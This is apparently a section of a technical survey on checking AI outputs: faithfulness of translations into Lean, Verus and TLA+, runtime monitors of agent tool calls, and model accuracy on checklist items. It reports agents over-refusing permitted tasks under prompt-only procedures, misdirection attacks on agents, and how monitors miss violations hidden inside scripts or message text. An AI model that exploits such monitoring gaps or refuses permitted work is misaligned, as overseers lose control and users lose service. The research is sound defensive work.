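Cornish and colleagues use the term "silent correction" for cases where a false input is translated into a true statement. A gate that checked a model's reasoning by translating each step into Lean and looking for a proof would pass such a false step, because the proof of its translation would be valid.

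### Other translation errors

A translation can also drop an assumption that the original sentence left unstated. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) discusses the statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The statement assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every assumption in the translation but does not contain the identity, so the translation is false even though the original statement is true. Three expert reviewers scored the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

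Another common error is a weakened conclusion. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to come from the collection. For the collection {[1, 2], [3]}, it would allow the answer [9].

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) adds changes in the order of "for every" and "there is". For example, "For every refund there is a manager who can approve it" does not mean that there is one manager who can approve every refund.

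### How often translations of mathematics are faithful

To measure silent correction, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked error-free. They had a language model change each step slightly to make it false. Eight models translated both versions into Lean, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute each translation. A faithful translator should produce provable statements from the original steps and refutable ones from the altered steps.

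Four of the models were small and trained specifically for translation, and all four often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, made this error most often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training aimed at producing correct Lean proofs causes the error. The other four models, which were general-purpose and included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made it less often.

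The test gives only a lower bound on unfaithfulness. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score, although its output would not express the content of the original steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested an agent on translating 227 whole theorem statements from graduate textbooks into Lean. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, could look up names in Lean's library, request a draft from a specialised model and revise its work in response to Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, which means that Lean accepted their syntax and types. Only 57.7% of the 227 were accepted as faithful by both of the models that judged them. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 statements that compiled but failed this test were wrong. Tolmach and Klaus quote figures of 89.5% and 60.5%, which come from an earlier version of the study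 with 400 statements.

Error messages from Lean increased the number of faithful statements the model wrote, but also the number of unfaithful ones that compiled. Without any tools, 54 statements compiled and the judges rejected 9. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The messages only help the model make a statement compile, and it can do that by changing the statement's meaning.

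Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and 94.3% and 96.0% of their statements compiled, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each model. The acceptance rate had been 20.7% when GPT-5.2 translated the statements itself without tools. Two AI reviewers examined the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and the other 50 to mistakes by the judge, defects in the textbook statements, or both. However, Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both newer models may have seen the textbooks in training.

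A judge's rejections become less reliable as translators improve, just as an imperfect checker's approvals become less reliable when more drafts are invalid. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of faithful statements and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. Then 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the statements are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful. A team with a strong translator would spend most of its review time on false alarms.

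### Testing specifications for programs

A program specification usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition describes the correct outputs for each input. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had models write both parts for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The models wrote them for Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs.

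The researchers tested each specification on concrete cases, as programmers test code. Their example is a program that takes a sorted list and a number and must return the number's first position in the list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent. They need four kinds of test to catch specifications that are too strong or too weak.

| Test | Example | Faulty specification it catches |
|---|---|---|
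| Accept a valid input | The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Requires every number to be larger than the last |
| Reject an invalid input | The list 3, 2, 3 | Checks only the length of the list |
| Accept a correct output | −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Allows only positions in the list |
| Reject a wrong output | 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Allows any position that holds the number |

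Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models did so for 21.5% to 25.5%. Counting only the tests that a specification should accept would raise GPT-5.3-Codex's score to 76.6%, so its specifications were often too weak to reject everything they should.

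Writing the specification could be harder than writing the program. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, it could solve 153 in Python. The model also judged its own specifications poorly, approving 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

Passing tests on sample inputs and outputs is weaker evidence than a proof that two specifications are equivalent. Wang and colleagues examined 13,716 generated files, each containing a program, a specification and a proof. Such tests rejected 23.6% of the files that Verus accepted. Verus could prove that the specification was equivalent to the benchmark's reference specification for only 63.2% of the files that passed the tests.

 

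A failed proof does not show that the two specifications differ, and sometimes the fault is in the reference. The researchers selected 61 of the 762 references for review and labelled 36 of them possibly defective. Adding a missing guarantee to one of these references made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against it.

Wang and colleagues also used Verus to look for preconditions that no input meets and postconditions that every output meets. This check needs no reference and would catch an impossible assumption like 3^x = 5. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks.

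### When the model of a system is not the system

Some proofs are about a simplified description of a program, so the description also has to match the program. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI can write such descriptions in TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many processes run at once. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the benchmark's team, explains what prompted it. The team had asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude's description passed the syntax check and ran, but it was essentially the one in the Raft paper's appendix and had little to do with etcd's code.

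The benchmark covers eleven systems. To test whether a description conforms to the code, the researchers record the real system running and split the record into single steps, each consisting of an action and the states before and after it. They then check whether the description allows each step. Leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and about 41% on a test of whether the description has the properties the system should have.

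Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper, a system whose servers elect a leader by voting, had two typical faults. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the description kept both, so it could reach vote counts that never occur in ZooKeeper. The description also blocked any message from a later election round, whereas the real code moves to that round and then processes the message. A proof based on this description would miss situations that arise in every election.

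Specula, an agent the same team built for this task, now gets full scores for conformance and properties on all the current tasks. But the conformance test covers only what happened in the recorded runs. In one case, a locking action never occurred in the recording, so the test could not check it.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend using fixed rules, rather than a language model, to translate code into a formal model. Correcting an error in a rule fixes every translation that uses that rule. A less demanding option is to compare the program and the formal model on generated inputs, as Andrews and Zhang did for Python functions.

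### Checking a translation against the original sentence

Most requirements have neither a reference specification nor code to compare with. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a round trip instead:

1. A language model translates the requirement into logic.
2. The model translates the logic back into English, without access to the original sentence.
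3. The model translates the new English sentence into logic.
4. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent.

If they differ, a model identifies the step that went wrong and repairs it, and the check runs again. The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. With Claude Opus 4.6, 44.7% of the traffic rules passed at first and 85.3% after up to three repairs.

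One of the researchers then judged 25 translations without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that a translation that fails the round trip should be checked and may still be faithful.

A pass does not prove that the translation is faithful either. Suppose the shop's rule is "accept returns within 30 days, except for personalised items", and the first translation omits the exception. The English version made from that translation will omit it too, and so will the second translation. The two logical versions then agree, so the check passes even though both are wrong.

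When two versions differ, the solver can produce a counterexample, a case that they treat differently. If one version of the 30-day rule requires fewer than 30 days and the other allows exactly 30, the counterexample is a return on day 30. The shop's manager doesn't need to read any logic to decide whether that customer should get a refund. The manager's answer settles that case, but comparing the versions won't reveal an exception that both omit.

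Another approach is to show people what the formal statement means. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean. A student can click on any step to see a plain-English account of how the tool interpreted it. The tool also highlights ambiguous references and shows its guess at their meaning. The researchers studied 23 participants alongside a classroom trial. The accounts could help a student notice that the tool had changed the meaning of a step. But a language model writes them, so an account can match what the student meant even when the Lean statement does not.

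A controlled query language avoids this problem. It reads much like English, but each sentence has one formal meaning, fixed in advance. Astrogator, a research system for checking generated scripts that configure servers, asks the user to confirm a query in such a language and then checks the script against it. For the shop, a query might read "the refund is at most the price paid for the order". No model translates the sentence the manager approves into the condition the gate enforces. The manager can still approve a sentence that leaves something out, and the language can express only the concepts its designers included.

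### How much of TRUTH can be formal

The shop can formalise the part of TRUTH that concerns payments. For the message "We have refunded $40 to your card", sent about order 48213, a first attempt at a condition might be "For every refund in the payment log for this order, the amount and the destination match the message."

This condition has the same fault as the theorem about 3^x = 5. If the log contains no refund for the order, there is nothing to compare with the message, so the condition holds and the gate releases a false message. The gate runs before the shop pays, so an order's first refund is never in the log yet, and a message stating any amount would pass. The shop needs to add a requirement that the log contain at least one refund for the order, and it has to check the message after sending the payment instruction.

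A few test cases would expose this error and others:

| Refunds in the log | Should the message pass? | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| $40 to the customer's card for this order | Yes | Whether the condition is too strong |
| None | No | Whether it holds when there is nothing to compare |
| $40 to the same card, for another order | No | Whether it checks the order |
| $40 as store credit for this order | No | Whether it checks the destination |
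| Two refunds of $20 to the card for this order | The shop must decide | Whether "refunded $40" can mean a total |

The last case would still fail the corrected condition, because neither refund is for $40. If the shop wants the message to pass, it has to compare the total instead.

The shop can treat statements about its policies in the same way. If someone had written the Air Canada chatbot's reply and the airline's policy as logical rules, a solver could have found a case where they conflict. One such case is a customer who has already travelled and applies within 90 days, whose claim would be valid under the reply but not under the policy.

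These conditions apply to structured claims, such as an amount, a destination and an order number, but the customer receives a sentence. A language model can extract the claims from the sentence, but it can make the same kinds of error as any other translator. The shop can avoid this step by having the model choose from approved sentences, such as "We have refunded [amount] to [payment method]", and having ordinary code fill in the blanks from the log. The gate can then check the claims exactly, but the assistant can no longer answer questions that the approved sentences don't cover.

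The shop still has to deal with misleading omissions. It could require any message that offers store credit to mention the customer's right to a cash refund. That rule is easy to check, but it covers only one omission that somebody at the shop anticipated, whereas TRUTH rules out every omission that would mislead the customer.

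## Monitoring and blocking an agent's actions

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act through tools. Suppose the shop gives its refund assistant four tools, which look up an order, check a customer's identity, pay a refund and send a message. A monitor receives each tool call before it runs and can block it. It checks each call in light of all the earlier ones, whereas a gate on text checks a single finished output.

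The earlier actions matter because the same call can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. For example, a monitor that keeps a running total for each order would stop the double refund that AMOUNT allows.

### Safety and liveness

The assistant might have two rules, "no refund before an identity check" and "every complaint is eventually answered". It breaks the first rule at a definite moment, when it pays a refund without checking the customer's identity, and no later action can undo the violation. There is no definite moment when it breaks the second rule, because it could still answer a complaint however long the complaint has gone unanswered.

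The rule about refunds is a safety property because every sequence of actions that violates it has a finite beginning after which every continuation violates it too. The rule about complaints is a liveness property because any finite sequence of actions can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker explain why in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They model monitors as security automata, which change state as they read a program's actions. To enforce a rule, a monitor must let only valid sequences of actions through and leave valid sequences unchanged.

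Suppose the assistant is about to open a complaint ticket. A sequence that ends with an open ticket is invalid, but it becomes valid if an answer follows. Halting the assistant before it opens the ticket may cut short a valid sequence, but if the monitor allows the ticket, the assistant may stop there and leave the sequence invalid. A monitor that can do nothing but halt the assistant avoids this dilemma only if the rule is a safety property, meaning that an invalid sequence can never become valid again.

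Ligatti and colleagues then consider a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. It can hold back actions while signalling to the program that they have run, then release them together once the whole sequence is valid. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as "a session that does anything must eventually write an audit entry".

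If the shop handled one complaint at a time, an edit automaton could hold back each ticket until the answer was ready. If no answer ever came, the ticket would never appear, so the visible record would obey the rule even though the customer was still waiting. The method fails when complaints overlap without end. Suppose the assistant opens tickets 1 and 2, answers 1, opens 3, answers 2, opens 4, and so on forever. It answers every complaint, but a ticket is always open, so the monitor can never release what it has held back.

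If every session ends, an edit automaton can in principle enforce any decidable rule that an empty session obeys, by holding back actions until the sequence is valid. But it can't hold back an action whose real result the program needs. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. The same is true of a payment that a bank has to confirm.

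Adding a deadline to the rule, as in "every complaint is answered within a day", makes it a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be undone later. The monitor can then detect a violation, but it can't prevent one by halting the assistant, because time still passes and halting doesn't answer the complaint.

### Following a rule through a conversation

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present a monitor called ContrAgent. Its rules are formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. One of their examples allows a refund only after a policy check. The same formula works for an identity check:

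(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

It requires either that no refund happens until a check has happened, or that no refund ever happens. The second condition is needed because "until" also requires a check to happen eventually, which would wrongly rule out a conversation with neither a check nor a refund.

Software can turn the formula into a finite automaton. The table follows the automaton through a conversation in which the assistant first tries to pay too early.

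| Proposed call | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 48213 | No check yet | Allow | No check yet |
| Refund $40 | No check yet | Block | No check yet |
| Check identity | No check yet | Allow | Checked |
| Refund $40 | Checked | Allow | Checked |

Allowing the second call would have made both halves of the formula permanently false. ContrAgent removes a blocked call from its record and reports the missing step to the model so the model can correct itself. After the identity check, the first half stays true whatever the agent does next.

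The rule about complaints becomes G(complaint → F answer). After a complaint, this formula is unsatisfied until an answer follows, but no finite record makes it permanently false. ContrAgent therefore keeps the obligation open, reminds the model of it at the end of the session and records a failure if no answer follows. It can also enforce a stricter rule that the answer must be the next action, by rejecting everything else, although the model can still stop without answering.

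The refund formula accepts any identity check, even one that failed or was for a different customer. To exclude those cases, a rule has to refer to the data in the calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give such a rule for a retail assistant in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Before the assistant reads an order, it must have successfully looked up the user who owns that order. Rules can also include time limits. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a policy of this kind on logs they had written themselves. The policy permits a data export if consent was given 12 hours earlier, but not if it was given 48 hours earlier.

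### Why the next action can be easier to judge

An exact gate for a model that can write any text requires a decidable condition, and Amer and colleagues prove a similar theorem for monitors. Let Bad be the set of forbidden finite sequences of actions. Bad must exclude the empty sequence and include every continuation of each sequence in it. An exact monitor stops every action that would turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one, and stops no others. Such a monitor exists if and only if Bad is decidable.

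If an algorithm decides Bad, the monitor can run it on the actions so far plus the proposed one. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can decide whether a sequence is in Bad by feeding the monitor its actions one at a time and checking whether the monitor stops any of them. If Bad is undecidable, every sound monitor prevents infinitely many permitted sequences from finishing, and every permissive monitor lets infinitely many forbidden ones through.

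The theorem helps because Bad can be decidable even when the matching question about a program's text is not. An example is the script that deletes the order database only if a simulated program e halts. No checker can tell from the text of every such script whether it will delete the database. But Bad is the set of sequences that contain a deletion, which a program can recognise by checking each action. The monitor lets the simulation run and stops the script if it tries to delete the database, which never happens if e runs forever.

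This exactness depends on three assumptions. First, someone must have named the harmful actions in advance. That is easy if the agent has a separate tool for deleting records. If it deletes them through a general tool for running commands, the monitor has to interpret the text of each command to detect a deletion.

Second, the monitor must observe every action. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent called a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file, without the integrity check that the rules required between the two steps. Both steps happened inside the script, so the monitor had no record of them and missed the violation.

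Third, the monitor must be able to stop an action before it takes effect. Even then, stopping an agent can leave a job half done. If the monitor halts the refund assistant between the payment and the message, the customer gets the money without an explanation.

### When the harm is in a message

The advantage disappears if the forbidden event is sending a particular text. Suppose the assistant's next action is to send a message, and let B be the set of forbidden messages. The sequence that writes a message w and sends it is in Bad exactly when w is in B. An exact monitor would therefore decide B, so if B is undecidable, no exact monitor exists. The monitor has to judge the same text as a gate would, with the same difficulties. For TRUTH, it can supply a record of the refunds the assistant has paid, but something still has to interpret the sentence.

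Amer and colleagues note an exception for cases where the harm is something the recipient does later and a monitor controls the recipient's actions. In those cases, the problem is again to recognise a named action. For example, a shop can monitor a server that runs a generated script, but not a customer who reads a misleading message.

Xiao and colleagues replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to misdirect agents. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attempts from 18.0% to 5.3% and blocked 0.8% of harmless runs. Its list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which improved its results. Of the attempts it missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call, so a monitor of tool calls had nothing to stop.

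Two of the studies also used R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agent behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues ran five general rules through a monitor, which flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent's more specific rules caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Because those rules came from R-Judge's own list of risk types, they may do worse on risks that the list omits. Both teams attribute many of the misses to harm that lay in the content of a text.

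A monitor can work alongside a separate text checker. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) combines checks of timing, location and text. In one scenario, a medical aircraft is not allowed to carry ammunition, but its cargo list mentions ammunition only in the free-text part. In simulations, the three checks together stopped every tested attack without a false alarm, while any one or two of them let many through. The researchers built these scenarios to need all three checks, so the result does not show how reliable a text checker would be on ordinary messages.

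### Catching violations that span several steps

VIGIL checks whether an agent followed the rules in the documentation for its "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. A language model translates the rules into formal policies, and a solver checks the agent's recorded actions against them. Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, including 72 in which the agent had broken a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which check each call as the agent proposes it, and with a language model that judged the whole run.

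| System | Violating runs caught, out of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent's false alarms came from its lists of permitted calls, which left out many harmless ones. VIGIL's came from translation errors. In one case, a rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to a single event. A VIGIL check took 4.38 seconds on average, including 4.05 for the translation. A shop whose rules rarely change could store the translation and reuse it.

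Recorded runs do not show how an agent would behave after a monitor blocked it, so Xiao and colleagues tested live agents on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, some of which the written procedure forbids. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
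| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, and the second model blocked more of them. With a weaker Gemini model, the prompt alone stopped 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. The weaker agent also completed fewer permitted tasks under ContrAgent than the stronger one did (68% compared with 90%), because monitoring doesn't make an agent more capable.

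ContrAgent did less well on 5,435 recorded SOPBench violations by 23 models, catching about 75% of them. To test whether mistakes in reading the records explained the misses, the researchers gave the monitor perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded. This raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that the monitor missed the remaining violations because no rule in the library covered them.

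### What the record has to contain

A rule about earlier events is useful only if the record includes those events. In the study of general rules, Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, an established program for checking logs against temporal formulas. Each of their five rules requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as a deletion, a payment or a data export. They applied the rules to existing records without running any agents.

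MonPoly flagged 71.8% of 483 recorded attacks in the STAC benchmark. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The AgentDojo records contain no approvals because the simulated user sends only one message, at the start. The rule "no payment without an earlier approval" therefore flagged every payment, as a simple list of risky tools would have.

The rules raised fewer false alarms when they relied on information that the records did contain. In the banking tasks, a rule against any unapproved payment flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. A rule against payments to anyone who had not appeared in earlier account data flagged only 6, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The exact false-alarm rates are uncertain with only 25 harmless runs, but pooled data from other models also showed fewer false alarms.

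The lack of approvals is a fault of these benchmarks, since other records contain approvals. In τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations include the user's permission before the agent changes anything. A shop that wants to enforce rules about consent should therefore design its conversations so that customers can give consent, and log their answers.

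### What 100% conformance covers

Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues' system, reached 100% conformance with the specified policies in every test they report. For each proposed call, it uses a solver to check whether the policy could still hold if the call were added to the record. If the solver confirms that it could, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open models, it can do this during generation, as in constrained decoding.

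The researchers tested it on τ-bench. The table gives the results for 115 ordinary retail tasks. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether an agent has followed a policy.

| Model and safeguard | Followed the policy | Followed the policy and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
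| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

Agent-C also prevented all the harmful outcomes in 34 tasks where the user wanted something the policy forbids. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on ordinary tasks, 44% longer than the 333 seconds it took without a safeguard.

The 100% result follows largely from how Agent-C works. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the policy, it still does after any call that Agent-C allows. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the software implements the method correctly, but they provide little evidence about whether the policy is adequate.

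An agent can also follow every rule without completing its task. For example, an agent that never called a tool would break no rule about what must precede a refund. In the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C followed the policy every time but completed only 43.5% of tasks, so the second column of the table matters too.

Agent-C gives a weaker guarantee for obligations to act. While a conversation continues, it counts a record as compliant if some continuation could still satisfy the policy. If the model tries to finish before meeting an obligation, Agent-C can end the run with an error, but it can't make the model act. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without this error.

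A conformance rate also gives every rule equal weight, regardless of how much harm a violation does. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, against 37 rules. Claude 3.7 completed many tasks, but 97% to 99% of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When an agent had to complete a task and follow every rule in all four attempts, it succeeded on none of the tasks. Without that one rule, it succeeded on 19% to 59% of them, depending on the domain.

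Finally, the guarantee depends on the record being true. Some τ-bench policies require the user's explicit confirmation before an action, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, whose only effect is to record that the user has approved. If the shop required consent before a refund, Agent-C could guarantee that the model had called this tool before issuing the refund, but not that the model had asked the customer before calling it.

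## What a procedural checklist can verify

A tick on a checklist, like a call to Agent-C's `action_confirmed` tool, records a claim without proving it. A tick beside "amount checked" might mean that code compared the amount with the order database, that a model only read it, or that an employee ticks the box on every form.

### Four requirements for verification

A completed checklist verifies that an output has some property if the list meets four requirements:

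- **Decidable items.** Every item is a decidable condition.
- **Correct checkers.** Whoever or whatever ticks the items gives the right answer every time.
- **Same output.** The checkers examine the very output that the system is about to release, not an earlier draft or a description of it.
- **Implication.** An argument shows that any output satisfying all the items has the property.

Let L_i be the set of outputs that satisfy item i, and R the set of outputs that have the property. If the items are decidable and correct checkers examine the output itself, a list of n items gets all its ticks exactly when the output is in every L_i. The implication requirement is then

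L_1 ∩ L_2 ∩ … ∩ L_n ⊆ R.

A system that releases an output only when every item is ticked is therefore a gate. It is exact for the items taken together and sound for R. It is also permissive for R if every output with the property satisfies every item. Conversely, anyone can write the conditions of such a gate as a checklist. A checklist that meets all four requirements is thus a formal gate, and a clerk who never made a mistake could apply it as well as a program could.

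A checklist can verify even an undecidable property if the output comes with a proof of it that a proof checker accepts, as in proof-carrying code.

If a checklist fails any of the requirements, its ticks are evidence rather than proof. A tick from an imperfect checker multiplies the odds that an item is satisfied by a/b, where a is the share of satisfied items the checker ticks and b is the share of unsatisfied items it ticks. If a clerk ticks every box, the ratio is 1 and the ticks provide no evidence. A better checker cannot make up for a list whose items don't together imply the property, because every tick can be correct while the output still lacks the property.

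### Testing a refund checklist

Suppose the shop turns its five conditions into a checklist, which the refund assistant completes after writing each record. If all five items are ticked, the shop wants to conclude that it owes the customer this refund and that the message does not mislead.

The items for FORM, ORDER, AMOUNT and WORDING can meet the first two requirements, but the item for TRUTH, as written, meets neither. If the assistant ticks the items from its own reading, it may get any of them wrong, so the shop should have code tick the first four.

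The ticks also have to belong to the right record. Suppose that after the list is complete, the assistant makes the message friendlier by adding "The money will reach you tomorrow." The ticks now describe an earlier draft. The gate can catch such changes by storing a hash of the checked text with the ticks and blocking any record whose hash differs. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the text does.

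The list fails the implication requirement no matter who ticks the items. No item checks whether the customer is eligible, whether the shop has already refunded the order or where the money will go, so a refund can get five correct ticks and still be the second $40 refund for the same kettle. The shop can add items for these gaps, but not for ones nobody has thought of.

A narrower claim passes the test. If the shop takes the first four ticks to show only that the record meets those four conditions, code can meet all four requirements. The item about misleading messages can stay on the list as evidence.

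### How accurately models judge single items

A person or a language model has to check the items that code cannot. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 such yes-or-no items, each paired with a research report or the record of a coding agent's work. Two groups of people independently labelled every item, agreed on 90.4% and settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

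The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on satisfied and unsatisfied items, so a model that ticks everything gets 50%. The best scores were 94.7% on the reports, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 89.4% on the coding records, from GPT-5.4. Trained human annotators did about as well, averaging 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. If each of those two models were equally accurate on satisfied and unsatisfied items, a tick would multiply the odds that an item is satisfied by about 18 for the reports and 8 for the coding records.

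These items were clearer than many real ones. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or unverifiable, including requests for the "most up-to-date" information with no reference date. They might also have removed an item like "The message does not mislead the customer."

Some mistakes came from treating partial evidence as enough, and others from adding requirements that were not in the item. In an example of the first kind, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secrets or to mention this rule. The agent refuses and cites the rule. The checklist item is whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judging model ticks it because the key stayed secret, even though the agent disclosed the rule.

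Scientists often have to complete checklists for their papers too, and researchers have used these to test models. In an early experiment, *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), GPT-4 checked items from the author checklists of 15 papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and was right 86.6% of the time. The experiment included only items the authors had answered with "yes", so unmet items were probably rare. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review*, attribute half of the errors to functions the model lacked.

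More recently, *CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) reported 88.0% accuracy on reporting checklists for papers about AI in radiology, using Llama 3.1, an older open model, on an ordinary processor. Most errors concerned details that a paper left implicit or spread over several sections. The two figures are close, but the papers, checklists and models differ too much for a comparison to measure progress.

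Overall accuracy can also hide a failure to detect what is missing. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on applying a 37-item reporting checklist to 150 clinical trials. Experts had marked 69.7% of the items as met. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 80.6% correctly, only about 11 percentage points more than marking every item as met would have achieved. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The best F1 was 0.887 for met items and 0.385 for unmet ones.

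When a report never mentioned whether the methods had changed during the trial, models often marked the item "not applicable", although the CONSORT guideline treats this omission as a failure to report. The test's format may have added to the errors, because each model had to list only the unmet and inapplicable items, and any item it overlooked counted as met. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors in Evaluating STROBE* (2026), a similar study of observational research, found that models agreed less with senior experts on complex methodological items than on simpler ones.

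Checklist items that call for taste or judgement have no undisputed answer to measure against. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. For answer quality, which is comparatively easy to verify, agreement between the models and the people was 88% of the agreement among the people themselves. For two subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66%.

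Disagreement between models can still reveal a vague item. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three financial analysts on 4,052 items about financial reports. When the models disagreed among themselves, the analysts did too in 60.2% of cases. A team could use such disagreements to find items that need rewording.

### Whether a list improves the verdict

Splitting one judgement into several can help even when each answer is unreliable. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, such as length limits and required words. When the open model GPT-OSS-20B judged whole answers, it accepted 47.7% of the correct ones. When it judged one requirement at a time, it ticked 87.3% of those that were satisfied. Part of the difference arose because the model also considered content when judging whole answers,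 which the benchmark's rules ignore. When judging requirements separately, it also ticked 28% of the unsatisfied ones, so a tick only about tripled the odds that a requirement was satisfied.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) got mixed results in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and gave them to eight evaluator models. The evaluators chose the better answer in each of 885 pairs from the LLMBar dataset and scored 250 answers from InFoBench on a scale from 1 to 5. They also tried using the checklist only when an evaluator's repeated verdicts disagreed. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of evaluator and checklist method in the pairwise task, and in none of them in the scoring task.

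On the pairs, six of the eight evaluators did worst without a checklist, but no single way of writing checklists was best throughout. The human scores were a poor standard for the scoring task, because they correlated with each other at only 0.353 on its easy half and 0.519 on its hard half. Some checklist items lowered a model's agreement with these scores, but the researchers read a sample of those items and found over 85% usable. The human scores may therefore explain part of the disappointing result.

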